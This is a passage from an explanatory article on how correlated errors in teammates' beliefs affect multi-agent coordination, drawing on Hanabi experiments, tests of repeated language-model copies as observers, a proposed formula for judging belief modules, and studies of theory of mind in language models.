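| The team fails only if both are wrong | 4% | 20% |
| The team fails if either is wrong | 36% | 20% |

Each belief is 80% accurate in all four cases, but sharing errors makes failure five times as likely in the first row, where teammates can cover for one another, and almost halves the chance of failure in the second, where everyone must be right. Beaumaster and Schrater generalize this to any number of beliefs. They prove that a tendency for errors to occur together lowers the team's expected result when each further error does more damage than the one before, and raises it when each does less.

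In larger Hanabi teams, every player except Carl observes him, so a team of *n* players has *n* − 1 observers.

| Players | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers of Carl | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| All wrong, independent errors | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| All wrong, fully shared errors | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| At least one wrong, independent errors | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% |
| At least one wrong, fully shared errors | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

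With two players, there is only one observer, so sharing makes no difference and a two-player test can't detect this problem. The gap between the two kinds of error widens with each added player.

In four-player Hanabi, Beaumaster and Schrater compared independent errors with errors that all three observers of a player shared. With two or more lives, teams with shared errors lost 0.17 to 0.35 more of the achievable benefit than teams with independent errors, in all 16 settings tested. If a team with correct beliefs scores about seven points more than one that ignores beliefs, this is a loss of roughly 1 to 2.5 points per game. The main reason was that nobody could correct a shared mistake. An observer who understands the player's convention can tell them to keep a card the team can't replace, but nobody can do this when all three observers misunderstand it. Teams with shared errors lost 28%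 to 36% more of these cards.

Shared errors also raised the break-even accuracy by between 0.04 and 0.11. With five lives, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73. At an accuracy of 0.70, a team with independent errors gained 26% of the achievable benefit, while a team with shared errors did slightly worse than one that ignored its beliefs.

Beaumaster and Schrater expected shared errors to help in games with only one life, because a single misunderstanding can end such a game and shared errors affect fewer teammates. In the test, this advantage and the lost chance to correct mistakes cancelled out. The prediction was one of 21 that failed, out of 73 they had written down before running their tests. Of the rest, 48 came true, three came true in part, and one went unscored. Their prediction that shared errors would hurt teams in games with more lives came true.

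All the Hanabi games had four players, so the experiment doesn't show how the harm from wrong beliefs changes with team size. The coordinator also had no chance to learn how unreliable its beliefs were. A trained team might learn to give safer hints when its beliefs are poor, which would reduce the harm from both kinds of error.

### Shared errors in a public belief

In methods such as the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), all players compute the same public belief, so they share any error in it. Errors can arise when the program approximates the belief or has to guess a partner's conventions, but not when the belief is exact, as in the common-information theorem.

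Beaumaster and Schrater tested the second case with a module that infers each player's convention from how that player responds to hints. Everyone sees the same hints and responses, so all observers reach the same conclusion. With two or more lives, teams using this module gained 0.07 to 0.31 less of the achievable benefit than they would have with independent errors at the same accuracy. In two settings, the module's accuracy was above the break-even point for independent errors, but the team still did 0.23 worse than one that ignored its beliefs.

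These results don't show that players should replace a public belief with separate ones. In BAD, players need the same belief to work out what a teammate's move means, and with separate beliefs they could read the same move differently. In the experiment, the receiver of a hint always knows their own convention, so disagreement among the observers does no harm. An experiment in which such disagreement could hurt the team would be a fairer test of public beliefs.

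People who share information tend to make the same errors. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed a forecasting tournament in which some people worked in teams and saw one another's forecasts. Pairs from the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. The organisers may not have assigned people to teams at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways.

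### Copies of one language model

Beaumaster and Schrater used language models to supply beliefs for the Hanabi team, whereas in earlier experiments teams of language models kept written records of their beliefs. For each of 250 games, they gave every model a transcript of the first two rounds and descriptions of the two conventions, then asked which convention each player followed. Three copies of the same model served as the three observers of a player.

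The table covers only players who had received a hint, since the transcript contains no evidence about the others. The last column gives the number of independent observers, each as accurate as the model, that would all be wrong equally often. It is

log(probability that all three are wrong) / log(probability that one is wrong)

which is 3 if the copies' errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

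| Model | Accuracy | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Independent observers that three copies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

The error rate for one observer was 32% with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three observers were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. The errors that the better models still made were mostly the same in every copy. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misjudged a player, three other copies all did so 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 5.5.

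The copies share some of these errors because some players are hard for any model to judge. Four different Claude models together did slightly better than three copies of Claude Opus 5.5, misjudging a player 7.5% of the time, even though they were individually less accurate on average. At maximum reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was no more accurate, and its copies agreed on their errors as much as before.

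Copies also tended to give the same answer when there was no evidence. For players who had received no hint, most answers were "A", the convention the prompt listed first. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the two labels in a second test, most answers followed the label instead of the convention it described. All of these tests used variants of a single prompt. The models answered separately, so a team that discussed its answers might find some of these errors.

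### Judging a belief module by its accuracy

A designer who checks only whether a module's accuracy is above the break-even point for independent errors may accept a module that hurts the team or reject one that would help. In Hanabi, five language-model teams would have passed this check but did worse than a team that ignored its beliefs.

In the worker task, the same check would have rejected useful modules. Beaumaster and Schrater trained seven classifiers to guess each worker's hidden rule. The classifiers were right only 42% to 53% of the time, below the break-even accuracy at every penalty, but acting on their guesses still beat doing nothing in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and penalty. Fewer than 0.4% of the errors led to a worker being assigned a task of the wrong type, the only mistake that triggered the penalty.

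Beaumaster and Schrater prove that no rule based on accuracy alone can be right for every module if errors interact and acting on wrong beliefs can do harm. They propose estimating the benefit of acting with

benefit with no errors + Σ P(belief *u* is wrong) × *c*ᵤ + Σ P(beliefs *u* and *v* are both wrong) × *I*ᵤᵥ

Here *c*ᵤ is the change in the team's result when only belief *u* is wrong, and *I*ᵤᵥ is the further change when *u* and *v* are both wrong. The first sum is over all beliefs and the second over all pairs. Researchers can measure the changes by replaying games with one or two deliberate errors, and the probabilities by checking the module's guesses, without having the module play.

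In the example with Ann and Bob, if the team fails only when both are wrong, each *c* is 0 and *I* is −1, so independent errors give 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and shared errors give 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. If the team fails when either is wrong, each *c* is −1 and *I* is +1, so independent errors give 1 − 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.64 and shared errors give 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.80.

The number of pairs of beliefs grows quickly with the size of the team. Two Hanabi players have 2 beliefs about each other's conventions, which make one pair. Four players have 12 beliefs and 66 pairs, and five players have 20 beliefs and 190 pairs. The formula also leaves out the extra effect of three or more errors at once, which could matter more in larger teams. Beaumaster and Schrater tried adding the effect of all three observers being wrong about the same player, but this didn't improve the estimates, probably because 250 games were too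 few to measure that effect well.

They tested the formula on 57 combinations of language-model team and penalty, using half the games to make each decision and the other half to evaluate it. Over 20 random splits, the accuracy check approved an average of 3.2 clearly harmful combinations, while the formula approved none. However, the formula rejected an average of 9.3 helpful combinations, compared with 7.5 for the accuracy check. With 80 or more games available, letting the module play and measuring the score gave better decisions than the formula.

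A simpler remedy also worked in Hanabi. One version of the module that learns from responses to hints used a convention only with teammates it had already seen respond, and gave safe hints to everyone else. It beat the team that ignored its beliefs in all 30 settings. After watching a single round, it gained at least 0.30 of the achievable benefit, whereas acting on every belief lost between 0.18 and 0.74.

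### Wrong models that still serve well

Beliefs can be wrong and still lead to the right action. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, studied agents that choose among a fixed list of hypotheses about another agent. In one of their examples (names added here), Bob alternates between left and right, starting with left, and Ann has to match his direction once. She considers two hypotheses, that Bob always goes right or that he repeats left, right, right. Each predicts only about half of his moves correctly, but both correctly predict right on the second move, so Ann succeeds whichever hypothesis she believes.

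Suppose Ann's only hypothesis is that Bob goes right, left, right, left. She picks the opposite direction every time, expecting to succeed, and never finishes the task. Adding a hypothesis that learns from Bob's moves would eventually get her out of this cycle.

Albrecht and colleagues also give a general condition under which wrong hypotheses do no harm. They compare an agent that knows how the others behave with one that relies on its hypotheses. Suppose the situations in the task can be grouped so that both agents move between groups with the same probabilities, and no group contains both finished and unfinished situations. Then both agents have the same chance of finishing within any given number of steps. The hypotheses can be wrong about individual moves as long as they don't change the probabilities of moving between groups.

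To check this condition, a designer has to know how the other agents really behave, which an agent can't know during a game. The agent's own beliefs are a poor guide, because if Ann becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, this shows only that the others on her list fit worse. Albrecht and colleagues therefore designed a statistical test that compares another agent's moves with moves sampled from a hypothesis, and rejects the hypothesis if they differ too much.

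The value of a wrong model also depends on how an agent plans with it. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, tested this in a two-player war game. They compared RHEA, a planner that repeatedly adjusts a whole sequence of moves, with MCTS, which builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its effort on the next one. The table shows how often each won in 500 games against an opponent that attacks only when it outnumbers the enemy ten to one.

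| Planner's model of the opponent | RHEA | MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| Wrong: attacks at three to one and never reinforces | 48.0% | 51.8% |
| None: assumes the opponent does nothing | 53.2% | 49.6% |

With 500 games per cell, a difference of a few points could be chance, but tests with 2,000 games for each model showed the same pattern. RHEA did better with a model than without one only when the model was close to the truth, while MCTS did better against this opponent with every model Goodman and Lucas tried. But in a tournament that also included other planners, both did better on average without a fixed model. Goodman and Lucas suspected that wrong models hurt RHEA more because it relies on predictions several moves ahead. Shortening its plans reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

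### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

A correct prediction helps only if the agent uses it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to it. They measure the first by the share of moves an agent predicts correctly, and the second by how many points it loses compared with the best possible response.

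Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1, so random play falls 1 point per round short of perfect play on average. Llama 2 70B correctly predicted 96.8% of the partner's moves. Playing the best reply to each prediction would have left it only 0.05 points per round short of perfect play, but it fell 0.97 short, almost as much as random play. A later model, Llama 3 70B, still fell 0.24 points per round short when it was told what its partner was about to do. A simple learner that had to discover the partner's habit fell 0.08 short.

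By contrast, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a small model trained to reason step by step, predicted only 64% of the moves but lost just 0.07 points per round. An agent can therefore respond well to a partner whose moves it predicts poorly, as off-belief learning did with the human-like Hanabi bots. These are old models and very simple games, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

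Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, made a similar comparison in a simulated house. Each agent knows different things and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may place a bowl on a table, and another may have to confirm that it is there. The benchmark includes a task only if the agents can complete it when they all know everything, so failures should come from gaps in what the agents know about one another. At the end, the researchers ask each agent what another knows.

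On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven language models completed any task in all three attempts, but on average they answered 45% of the questions correctly. These figures exaggerate the gap between acting and answering, because the first counts only tasks completed three times out of three. In single attempts, Gemini Pro completed 6.7% of the hard tasks and answered 63.3% of the questions correctly. On the standard tasks, it completed 39.2% and answered only 27.5% correctly, so acting was not always harder than answering. Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks largely from examples that leading models of the time had failed, and one of those models, GPT-5.4, was among the seven they tested. They traced 93% of a sample of failures to poor coordination over who knew what, such as an agent not sharing information that a teammate needed.

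More capable models may be better at noticing a teammate's problem without being much better at acting on it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that 62% of the strongest models' failures came after the model had noticed the problem, and that weaker models more often missed it altogether. In tests involving conflict with teammates, the model gave in and failed the task in 1,031 runs, and in 86% of these it had objected at least once.
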